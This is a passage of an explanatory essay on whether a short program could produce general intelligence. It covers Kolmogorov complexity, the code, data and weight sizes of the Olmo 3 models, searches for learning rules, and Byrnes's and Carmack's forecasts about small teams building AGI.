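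No computer can calculate Legg and Hutter's score either, so it has to be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling short random programs in a very simple language and using them as test environments. MC-AIXI did best of the agents they tried. The test ranked the agents by intelligence as most people would, but all were far below the level at which the measure would be interesting.

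In 2024 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Kee Siong Ng and Hutter described an AIXI-style agent that lets a person add new models of the environment while it runs. The agent gives more weight to models that predict well, much as in the example of the 1,000 specialists. The researchers tested it on controlling a simulated epidemic. In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory behind AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict, and so must also predict their own actions. AIXI cannot do this because it is uncomputable, so it is not among the programs it considers.

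The most direct recent attempt to approximate Solomonoff's method came in 2024, when Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on the output of random programs run on a small universal computer. The networks learned to predict the output of programs they had not seen before. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. The researchers needed only a short program to generate the data and an ordinary training procedure, but the resulting ability to predict is stored in the networks' weights.

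## What working AI systems show about code length

Large language models resemble the networks that learned from random programs, but on a far greater scale. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Most companies keep the code and data behind their best models secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes both.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the institute's models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). The sizes of its main parts are very unequal:

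| Part | Amount | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | A few numbers | Under 100 bytes |
| Architecture settings | 14 entries | Under 1 kilobyte |
| Training code, without libraries | Tens of thousands of lines | Roughly 1–2 megabytes |
| Weights | 32 billion numbers | 64 gigabytes |
| Training text | 5.8 trillion tokens | About 12 terabytes |

The figure for code is a rough estimate that leaves out PyTorch, a general library for neural networks. PyTorch has more than a million lines, many of which serve other models and hardware. The 14 settings include the number of layers (64) and how many numbers represent each token (5,120). To understand them, a reader must already know how a transformer, the standard design for language models, works. The storage figure for the text assumes 17 bits per token, enough to choose from a vocabulary of about 100,000.

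Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 5.8 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations

Training Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per chip. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, needed another 21 days on 224 chips. The improved version scores 78 per cent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and 80 per cent on a set of logic puzzles, but only 31 per cent on PopQA, a test of obscure facts.

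### The algorithm in 200 lines

Much of the training code is there to make training fast. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, removed that part in *microgpt* (2026), a single file of 200 lines of Python that uses no outside libraries. It trains a tiny version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a list of people's names. For each name, it does the following:

1. It represents each letter as 16 numbers, to which it adds another 16 for the letter's position.
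2. It compares each letter with the ones before it and mixes in information from those that match best. This step is called attention.
3. A small two-layer network transforms the result.
4. The program turns the output into a probability for each of 27 symbols that could come next (26 letters and a marker for the end of the name).
5. The program uses backpropagation to adjust all the parameters slightly.

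The letters need 27 × 16 parameters going in and as many coming out, the positions 16 × 16, attention 4 × 16 × 16, and the two-layer network 2 × 16 × 64:

432 + 432 + 256 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 4,192 parameters

According to a MarketNews summary of Karpathy's post, training takes about a minute on a laptop and reduces the loss from about 3.3 to 2.37. Guessing at random among 27 symbols gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3, and a loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing among about 11. After training, the program can invent plausible new names.

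The summary also lists what the program lacks compared with ChatGPT: a tokenizer that splits text into word fragments, calculation on graphics chips, billions of parameters, trillions of tokens, the later training that makes a model useful, and the systems that serve it to users. Karpathy writes that everything outside the program "is just efficiency."

However, the program is too inefficient to train a large model. If it trains on a thousand names with about 7,000 letters in all, it performs about 3 million useful operations a second. At that rate, the computation that went into Olmo 3 would take about 12 billion years.

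Karpathy's nanochat, from October 2025, is a more practical program. It has about 8,000 lines, not counting PyTorch, and covers everything from the tokenizer to a chat page. It trains a model with 561 million parameters for about $100. That model solved about 8 per cent of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, while the base version of Olmo 3 solves 81 per cent. Both models are transformers, but Olmo 3 had better data and almost 30,000 times as much computation.

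### Counting the weights

A computer that runs the same code on the same data will arrive at the same weights if it also makes the same random choices. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an animated guide to microgpt, explains that the program fixes all of these choices with one number, the seed 42. The weights therefore need no description of their own:

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

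Large training runs usually come out slightly different each time, because rounding errors depend on the order in which thousands of processors add their results. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat.

The description must also include the engineers' decisions, but these take few bits to record. In one stage, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, which control how much each example changes the weights. Finding the one they chose took 1,024 chips 36 hours, or about $74,000 at the same price per chip-hour, but recording the choice takes two bits.

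For Olmo 3, the right-hand side of the formula comes to over 12 terabytes, almost all of it data. Listing the 64 gigabytes of weights would be much shorter. What the code makes short is the description of the weights for someone who already has the data:

K(weights | data) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + c

This is a few megabytes, plus the parts of PyTorch that the training uses. Leaving out both the data and the weights would make the trained model look far simpler than it is.

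A description of the data can also leave out the weights. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training program, but only the sender has the text. The sender uses the untrained model's predictions to encode the first passage compactly, and the receiver decodes it with the same predictions. Both then train their models on that passage, which gives them identical weights, so the sender never has to transmit any. They use the improved model for the next passage, and so on. If the text took an average of 3 bits per token, a figure chosen for illustration, all 5.8 trillion tokens would fit in about 2.2 terabytes instead of 12. A network with billions of weights can therefore be part of a short description, if a short program learns them from the data.

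### A genome and a lifetime's experience

In this comparison, the code corresponds to the genome, the training text to experience, and the weights to synapses. Olmo 3's code is shorter than the 50 to 100 megabytes of human DNA under selection, though that DNA specifies the whole body, not only the brain.

The amounts of experience differ much more. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while Olmo 3's 5.8 trillion tokens are more than 4 trillion words, at least 40,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and move. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has seen about 10^14 bytes of visual data, eight times the size of Olmo 3's text, but much of this data is repetitive because successive moments look similar.

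Text has an advantage over raw vision because people have already done much of the work of describing the world and reasoning about it. Olmo 3's training data also includes worked reasoning and examples of following instructions, some of which other AI models wrote. To the extent that the text supplies special-purpose methods, as Hutter said a teacher could, the resulting abilities don't show what the short code could discover on its own.

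The text also took a lot of preparation. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, filtered them down to 38.7 billion, and removed duplicates to leave 9.7 billion. They then sorted these by topic with a classifier trained partly on labels from two of OpenAI's models. A full count of the engineering would have to include these tools, but a count of the learning algorithm would not.

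### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen doubted that a thousand lines of code would be enough for artificial intelligence, which he said must match or exceed human thinking ability. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he also doubted that anyone would find "a really easily-described neural network" that implements it.

He estimated the description's length starting from the 125 million DNA letters that differ between humans and chimpanzees. He supposed that half the difference concerns the brain, which at 2 bits per letter gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. He compared this with 25 million words of English, more than one person could master but perhaps within reach of a group of specialists. He guessed that those bits contain the most interesting principles of human thought, but he allowed that the figure might be a huge overestimate.

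Existing training programs are a small fraction of that length, so his more optimistic possibility now looks more plausible than his main estimate. Recent evidence also counts against his doubt about the network. A textbook can define a transformer in a few pages, and transformer language models now write software and prove theorems. They may not match people in everything, but that gap gives little reason to think the network itself must be hard to describe.

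Nielsen's figure of a thousand lines is harder to judge. The 200 lines of microgpt state a complete learning algorithm, but no computer could use them to train a capable model in a reasonable time. With PyTorch, several hundred lines are enough to train a basic language model efficiently. Whether such a program fits within Nielsen's thousand lines depends on whether PyTorch's own code counts, and he did not say. No one has shown that such a program reaches his standard of human ability.

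He also thought the idea was worth pursuing whether or not it was true, because optimists try new things, so unjustified optimism often produces more research than well-founded pessimism. The success of simple networks at large scale supports this view.

### Architecture and content

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson used the blog *Overcoming Bias* to debate what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky argued that a few improvements in architecture, the general design that lets a mind learn and solve problems, had made the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson put more weight on content, the huge number of facts and skills that a mind acquires. He admired Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, because Lenat took seriously how much a mind needs to know.

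Hanson was right that content is important. Olmo 3's architecture closely follows OLMo 2's, with largely identical settings, but their results differ greatly. On the 2024 AIME competition, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 4.6 per cent and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6 per cent. The main changes were in the training data, including long examples of reasoning, and in a longer stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. That stage is partly a change to the learning procedure, so content does not explain all of the improvement.

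Yudkowsky was right to doubt that people would have to enter the content by hand. Lenat's team entered tens of millions of statements, but their system did not come close to the range of a modern language model, which learns far more from ordinary text through a uniform procedure.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple architecture can replace much accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that general intelligence would need many more tools.

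Language models have weakened Hanson's reply, since one simple architecture now handles translation, programming and mathematics. But they support Yudkowsky's side less clearly than AlphaGo Zero did, because they learn from human writing and have so far been unable to do without it.

### Simple methods for complicated minds

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered a way to reconcile these positions in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can find and store such content. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computation had eventually beaten methods based on human knowledge of the subject.

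Like Turing's proposal of a child machine, Sutton's argument supports a short description only for the learning algorithm. It doesn't establish how short, because a general method could take a thousand lines of code or a million.

The growth of language models fits his prediction that computation would win, but their training data still reflects plenty of human judgement. Olmo 3's filters, for example, delete lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". Within each topic, the researchers discard the lowest-quality 40 per cent of documents and repeat the best up to seven times.

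Sutton does not regard language models as a clear vindication of his view. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

### Learning rules found by search

If researchers should let machines discover the contents of minds, they might also let machines discover the learning rule. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried this with simulated evolution. It started with empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations, then repeatedly changed programs at random, tested them and copied the better ones.

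On simple artificial tasks, an evolutionary search found a program of only a few dozen instructions that trains a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. When the search started from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task. It added something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, when the program was fitting its examples too closely. When the program had to learn quickly, the search made the weight adjustments shrink over time.

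A computer could test thousands of these programs a second because each one learned a very small task. Testing a candidate for general intelligence this way could take years of training. The search also relied on operations its designers had supplied, such as matrix multiplication.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because an action may affect rewards much later. When Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took it up, they described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas as predicting future reward. Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind published DiscoRL, a rule that competes with the best human designs. They found it as follows:

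1. A "meta-network" with random weights serves as the learning rule. At first it teaches nothing useful.
2. Many agents play different video games, and each uses this rule to learn from its results.
3. The search measures how well the agents play and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would have learned better.
4. It makes the change and repeats the process.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Some turned out to anticipate large rewards, and others to anticipate how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions.

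The researchers discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on other games. A second version, which also learned from those other games, did well on three more it had not seen, including the dungeon game *NetHack*. Lehman (2025) writes in a *Nature* commentary that the rule outperformed human-designed ones on several unfamiliar tasks. The search for the first version took about 600 million steps in each game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments.

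Other searches have used far more computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that such experiments can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). It also says that the resulting rules often work poorly outside the tasks used to find them.

DiscoRL's rule is a set of network weights, so printing it would take more space than printing a textbook rule. Even a network of 100,000 weights takes 400 kilobytes at four bytes each, as much as 10,000 lines of code. But Oh and colleagues made every part of the search deterministic, so the same accounting applies as for a language model:

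K(rule) ≤ K(search program) + K(games) + K(seed) + c

Atari cartridges hold between 2 and 16 kilobytes, so all 57 games take up less than a megabyte. Adding the search program and an Atari emulator would probably bring the total to a few megabytes, not counting libraries. A rule can have a fairly short description even if no person could write it down as an equation.

A newer approach searches over code that people can read. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best. One standard method for these games records how much better each alternative move would have done, called its regret, and then favours moves with high regret. AlphaEvolve found a version that changes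 how quickly it discounts old regrets when the results become unstable. The search needed a large language model, but a description of the new algorithm does not have to include that model.

These searches show that machines can improve short learning rules when testing each attempt takes little compute. None found a general learner. People still supplied the tasks, the measure of success and, in most cases, the neural networks that the rules trained.

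### Two readings of the record

On an optimistic reading, a short algorithm for general intelligence is already mostly known. Transformers, backpropagation and a simple prediction task take a few hundred lines of code, and reinforcement learning adds a few hundred more. The same procedure learns languages, programming and mathematics without a separate design for each. The rest of the code makes training faster. The remaining weaknesses may shrink with more computation, since Olmo 3, which used more than nanochat, is better at arithmetic.

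On the other reading, engineers have not found the algorithm that lets people learn so much from so little data, and have compensated with more data, computation and careful preparation. Most language models' weights also stay fixed after training, whereas people keep learning. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained models on 100 million words or fewer. The best models learned a good deal of grammar, but none developed broad reasoning ability.

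Defenders of the optimistic reading can reply with Zador's point that evolution gives children a head start, so some of a model's training may replace what the genome supplies. But the functional part of the genome holds at most about 100 megabytes, and Olmo 3 was trained on over 100,000 times as much text. Raw text contains less useful information per byte than DNA refined by selection, so the ratio exaggerates the difference. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless current training is a very inefficient way to learn.

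The compact-algorithm thesis is about learning from ordinary experience, whereas language models learn from trillions of words of selected text. They are strong evidence that a short program can acquire very broad abilities when people have already written down most of the knowledge it needs, but weaker evidence that a program of that length could learn as a child does.

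## From a short program to an easy discovery

Suppose a few thousand lines of code could learn as a child does. A team that wanted to build this program could not infer from its length how long it would take to run, how much data it would need, how much effort it would take to find, or how many people would have to work on it.

A short program can take a very long time to run. AIXItl is short, but it would take trillions of years to choose one action. A short program can also need a lot of data. One line of code can count how often a coin lands heads, but telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time takes about a million flips, and a cleverer program couldn't do it with a thousand.

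A short program can be hard to find, as in the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before it stops. A machine with five internal states has a table of ten entries, each with 21 possible values, so it can be written in 44 bits. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration finally proved in 2024 that it was the winner.

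A short result can also take many people to find. In 2015, two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The result was a five-digit number, which fits in 17 bits, and the paper had 5,154 authors.

Long objects can be easy to find, too. Olmo 3's weights take up 64 gigabytes, yet a routine procedure found them in a couple of months.

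### Searching without understanding

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to find a program automatically for any problem where a computer can check the answers. Levin search runs every program at once and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computer's time. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about:

t × 2^ℓ steps

For a program of 200 bits, or only 25 typed characters, the factor 2^ℓ is about 1.6 × 10^60. For a 25-megabyte program, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, the factor has 60 million digits and would take 20,000 pages to print.

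Testing candidate programs would also be expensive. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10^23 operations of computation, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. If each candidate needed a lifetime of learning before it could be judged, the money spent on the largest training runs of that year would have paid for about a thousand candidates, enough to test every ten-bit program.

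The computer scientist Eric Baum made this difficulty central to his account of the mind in *What Is Thought?* (2004). He agreed with supporters of the compact-algorithm thesis that the mind comes from a compact program. He argued that a short program that copes with a vast range of situations must have captured real structure in the world, and that understanding consists of capturing this structure. But finding such a program takes an enormous amount of computation. Evolution did that computation over billions of years, so Baum saw no reason to expect programmers to match the result quickly by hand.

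A 1988 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest supports him. They proved that, for a neural network of just three simple neurons, deciding whether any choice of weights would fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In practice, engineers avoid this problem by using far more neurons than the task requires. Larger networks have many good settings, and backpropagation usually finds one. Baum's argument therefore applies most strongly to programs close to the shortest possible. A researcher who accepts a longer program may find one much sooner.

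### Short descriptions and secret codes

The cryptographers Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass linked the difficulty of finding short descriptions to the security of encryption in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). They used a version of Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit:

Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps

Here t is a fixed power of the length of x. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ can be computed by running every program for at most t steps, though this takes exponential time.

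A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for a non-negligible share of strings.

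The connection comes from a function that runs a program of a given length for t steps, then returns the length and the program's output, x. Reversing this function means finding a program of that length that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do this efficiently could try lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first that worked would be Kᵗ(x). So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, this function is hard to reverse.

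The proof in the other direction uses encryption. A one-way function makes it possible to stretch a short random key into a long string that looks random. The string has a short description, because a small program can generate it from the key. An efficient way to compute Kᵗ would show that the description is short, so the string could be told apart from a random one and the encryption would be broken.

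Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do exist, no efficient method can find the shortest description of every string it is given. But this result concerns methods that must work on almost all strings, so it doesn't settle how hard it is to find one particular program. General intelligence also doesn't require the shortest program, since one ten times as long would do.

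### Searching with understanding

People do not look for programs by trying every string. They break a problem into parts and test each part separately. If a 200-bit program consists of ten parts of 20 bits, and a programmer can tell when each part is right, the search takes at most:

10 × 2^20 ≈ 10 million tries

Researchers also start with knowledge. If y is everything they already know, the relevant length for the search is the conditional complexity K(program | y). Knowledge that settled 180 of the 200 bits would leave about a million candidates. For general intelligence, y includes mathematics, seventy years of AI research, and whatever neuroscientists can learn from brains.

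A working brain provides a hint only to the extent that people can work out how it operates. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard methods of brain research on a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games such as *Donkey Kong*. They had far better data than anyone has for a brain, including a complete wiring diagram and the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They disabled the transistors one at a time and found some that were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*. But these transistors did simple operations that happened to matter for that game, and the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

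A brain might be easier to understand than a microprocessor if it repeats one circuit many times. But the difficulty of discovery depends on how much of the design remains unknown after all these hints, and nobody has estimated that amount.

### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes makes the strongest current case that a short program could lead to a cheap and sudden breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls the human cortex an existence proof for a learning algorithm far more powerful than today's. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, by his count, and people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets without anyone modifying the brain's design.

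He expects a future AGI to work the same way. If a copy wanted to do industrial design or control an unfamiliar robot, it would learn how, so engineers would not need a separate research project for each use. He thinks language models lack this ability and will never gain it, no matter how large companies make them.

His main numbers, all guesses, are as follows. "Superintelligence" here means AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

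| Quantity | Byrnes's forecast |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level AGI | About one consumer gaming GPU |
| Training computation | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Length of a training run | Perhaps a couple of weeks on more powerful hardware |
| Research needed to get from clearly relevant to superintelligent | 0–30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0–2 years |
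| Arrival of the new approach | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 |

The figures for computation and training time roughly agree. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100 chips, which Byrnes mentions as a likely setup, can together perform about 10^16 operations a second, so they would need 23 days at full speed. A gaming GPU with a tenth of an H100's speed would take over six years. He suggests that the gaming GPU might finish in many months, which would require fewer total operations.

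Byrnes's forecast of 0 to 30 person-years counts only the work done after the new approach can already do impressive things that language models cannot. He thinks most of the work comes before that point, and he notes that researchers have not yet worked out how the cortex learns, despite decades of effort and billions of dollars. So even on his account, the whole discovery could be very expensive.

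He expects the last step to be short because a system that learns for itself can't copy human knowledge as a language model does. It has to develop its abilities on its own, and whatever lets it reach human level should also take it beyond that level. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. He adds that once researchers understood the brain's main algorithm, they could fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

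### Why nobody has found it yet

A common reply to Byrnes is that companies would already have found an algorithm this valuable. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but he lists simple ideas that arrived late, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody has solved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof might still turn out to be elegant.

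These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed. The suitcase and the bat are weak parallels, though, because few people were looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better parallel, but it also suggests that many talented people can search for a short answer for more than 160 years without finding it.

Another reply is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expected them to remain useful tools, like search engines or code libraries. That comparison already looks weak, since language models now write software and prove theorems. He also said he would not much care if they made the discovery, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But whether they make it matters for the claim about small teams, since the organisations with the most computing power can run the most language models as researchers.

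### Objections in the comments

The most detailed objection under *Foom & Doom 1* comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. He argues that researchers will have a worse version of the algorithm before they have the full one. They could combine it with language models or make up for its inefficiency with a large data centre. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

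Greenblatt also denies that a simple core implies quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey most of the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He estimates that, for systems related to AlphaZero, going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A team with one GPU could not easily supply that, but a large company could.

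Byrnes answers that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm may do nothing impressive until it is almost complete. Another commenter objects that evolution works in small steps, each of which must be useful. The brain might therefore contain 20 separate innovations, and a team that found a few would have a weak or very expensive AGI and a lot of work left.

A good reply to this, from a third commenter, is that brain researchers need not make their discoveries in the order that evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but a copy of a modern engine, built piece by piece, may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

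Both patterns are possible, and some partial AI systems have been useful. If researchers have to build a complete system before they can tell whether any part is right, the final step would be sudden, but the search before it would be harder because they couldn't test parts separately.

### Carmack's attempt

Carmack's forecast of tens of thousands of lines of code is closer to a plan, since he set out to write them. In his 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said that each of the few missing insights would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He suspected that researchers had already published early forms of most of these insights and then forgotten them.

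People often leave out the conditions he attached to his claim that one person could write the code. The insights would have to be combined with "GPUs at scale" and widely available data. He guessed that running a human-level AGI would take thousands of GPUs and might cost $1,000 an hour at first. He rejected a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly surpasses people. He expected early systems to resemble a toddler with a learning disability, and thought "an army of engineers" and specialists in child development could then improve them.

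Carmack and Byrnes agree that the missing ideas are short but disagree on almost everything else. Carmack's lone programmer makes the discovery, and a much larger group with a data centre completes the work.

Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022, and Richard Sutton began working with him the following year. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk from that year in which Carmack described a robot that plays games on a real Atari console, using a camera to watch the screen and moving a physical joystick. He argued that researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts, whereas the real world keeps going.

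This is useful research on learning in real time, but it is far from AGI. He had given a 55 to 60 per cent chance of "signs of life" by about 2030, and they could still appear by then.

### Where past improvements came from

The recent history of language models offers some evidence about what small teams can do. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible by training small models with individual components removed and measuring how much more computation they needed.

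Most of the components saved less than half the computation. The main exception was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Early transformers contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 contributed another factor of 3.7, after DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data at the same rate. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain from all the improvements might have been only about 20-fold.

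A small team could therefore try the right idea, see only a modest improvement and abandon it. These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation, since the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But they fit a broader pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes many past improvements as more helpful at larger scales. Even a finding that is short to state can take many experiments to establish. The Chinchilla rule fits in one sentence, but DeepMind trained over 400 models to establish it.

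In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found evidence more favourable to small teams. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs.

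The table gives his estimates for six of them. The authors' numbers and main employers come from the original papers.

| Innovation | What it does | Authors | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 3, University of Edinburgh | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 8, mostly Google | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
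| AdamW | Adjusts weights during training | 2, University of Freiburg | 1.8 × 10^19 | – |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a network's values in a stable range | 2, Edinburgh and Zurich | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO | Divides training among many chips | 4, Microsoft | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | Makes attention use memory more efficiently | 5, mostly Stanford | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

All six papers had eight authors or fewer, and four came mainly from universities. The transformer, the largest single improvement in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, came from experiments on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat those experiments in about 11 hours at full speed. The transformer's advantage was visible in translation, the task its inventors were working on, so they didn't need a giant model to notice it.

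However, the original papers leave out most failed experiments, and Barnett did not count the earlier research that each paper built on or the later work of showing that an idea works at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028, almost as much as Olmo 3's entire training used.

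### Inventing a method and leading with it

Small groups can invent important methods, but building the most capable system also takes a great deal of computation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to separate the effect of computation from that of better methods. For the best models, computation accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the top model at the start, while methods shared across the field gave only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

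Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. Microsoft's models used computation about 60 times as efficiently as typical small developers' models. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written, and the calculation leaves out the computation used to produce that text, so it may overstate their efficiency.

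Catching up also seems to be getting easier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier work had put the fall at about 3-fold a year. This helps a small team that wants to repeat what a large company did a year or two before, but it is less relevant to a team that hopes to be the first to reach a new level of ability.

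DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, is a popular example of efficiency beating scale, but it still needed substantial resources. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At $2 an hour, the DeepSeek run alone would cost $5.6 million, and DeepSeek-V3's technical report lists well over a hundred contributors. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* also points out that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale.

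Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reads the history differently. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about 10-fold. One of his checks is a recent version of nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 when the original cost about $43,000 to train. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could break down as follows:

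6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

If he is right, researchers got most of the way to an efficient algorithm soon after they had the main idea, and few large algorithmic improvements were left to find. He expects the same after the next breakthrough. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is weak evidence. Much of the remaining saving came from better data and code, which also took a lot of work. The next breakthrough would avoid that work only if, as he expects, it needed little computation and did not rely on carefully prepared text.

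### What a small team would need

The conclusion that a small team could build AGI cheaply needs all of the following premises in addition to a short program:

1. The team can find the missing ideas with what people already know about brains and machines. A short program that nobody can recognise in advance would still take an impossible search.
2. The ideas show their value in small experiments. The transformer did, but the Chinchilla correction did not.
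3. The team can afford a full training run, including the failed attempts before it.
4. The learner does not need data or a simulated childhood that only a large organisation could provide.
5. Little engineering separates the first convincing result from AGI. This is the premise on which Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree most directly.
6. Larger groups neither find the ideas first nor copy them in time. Carmack said that leading laboratories could reproduce one another's announced work within a month or two, so the team would probably have to keep its results secret.

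The six premises are not independent, so the chance that all of them hold is not simply the product of their probabilities, which would be about 12 per cent if each were 70 per cent likely. For example, a learner that trained on one gaming GPU would also be cheap to experiment with, and a large data centre would give its owner less of an advantage. Much of Byrnes's case therefore depends on his estimate of training computation, which he states in *Foom & Doom 1* but does not defend there.
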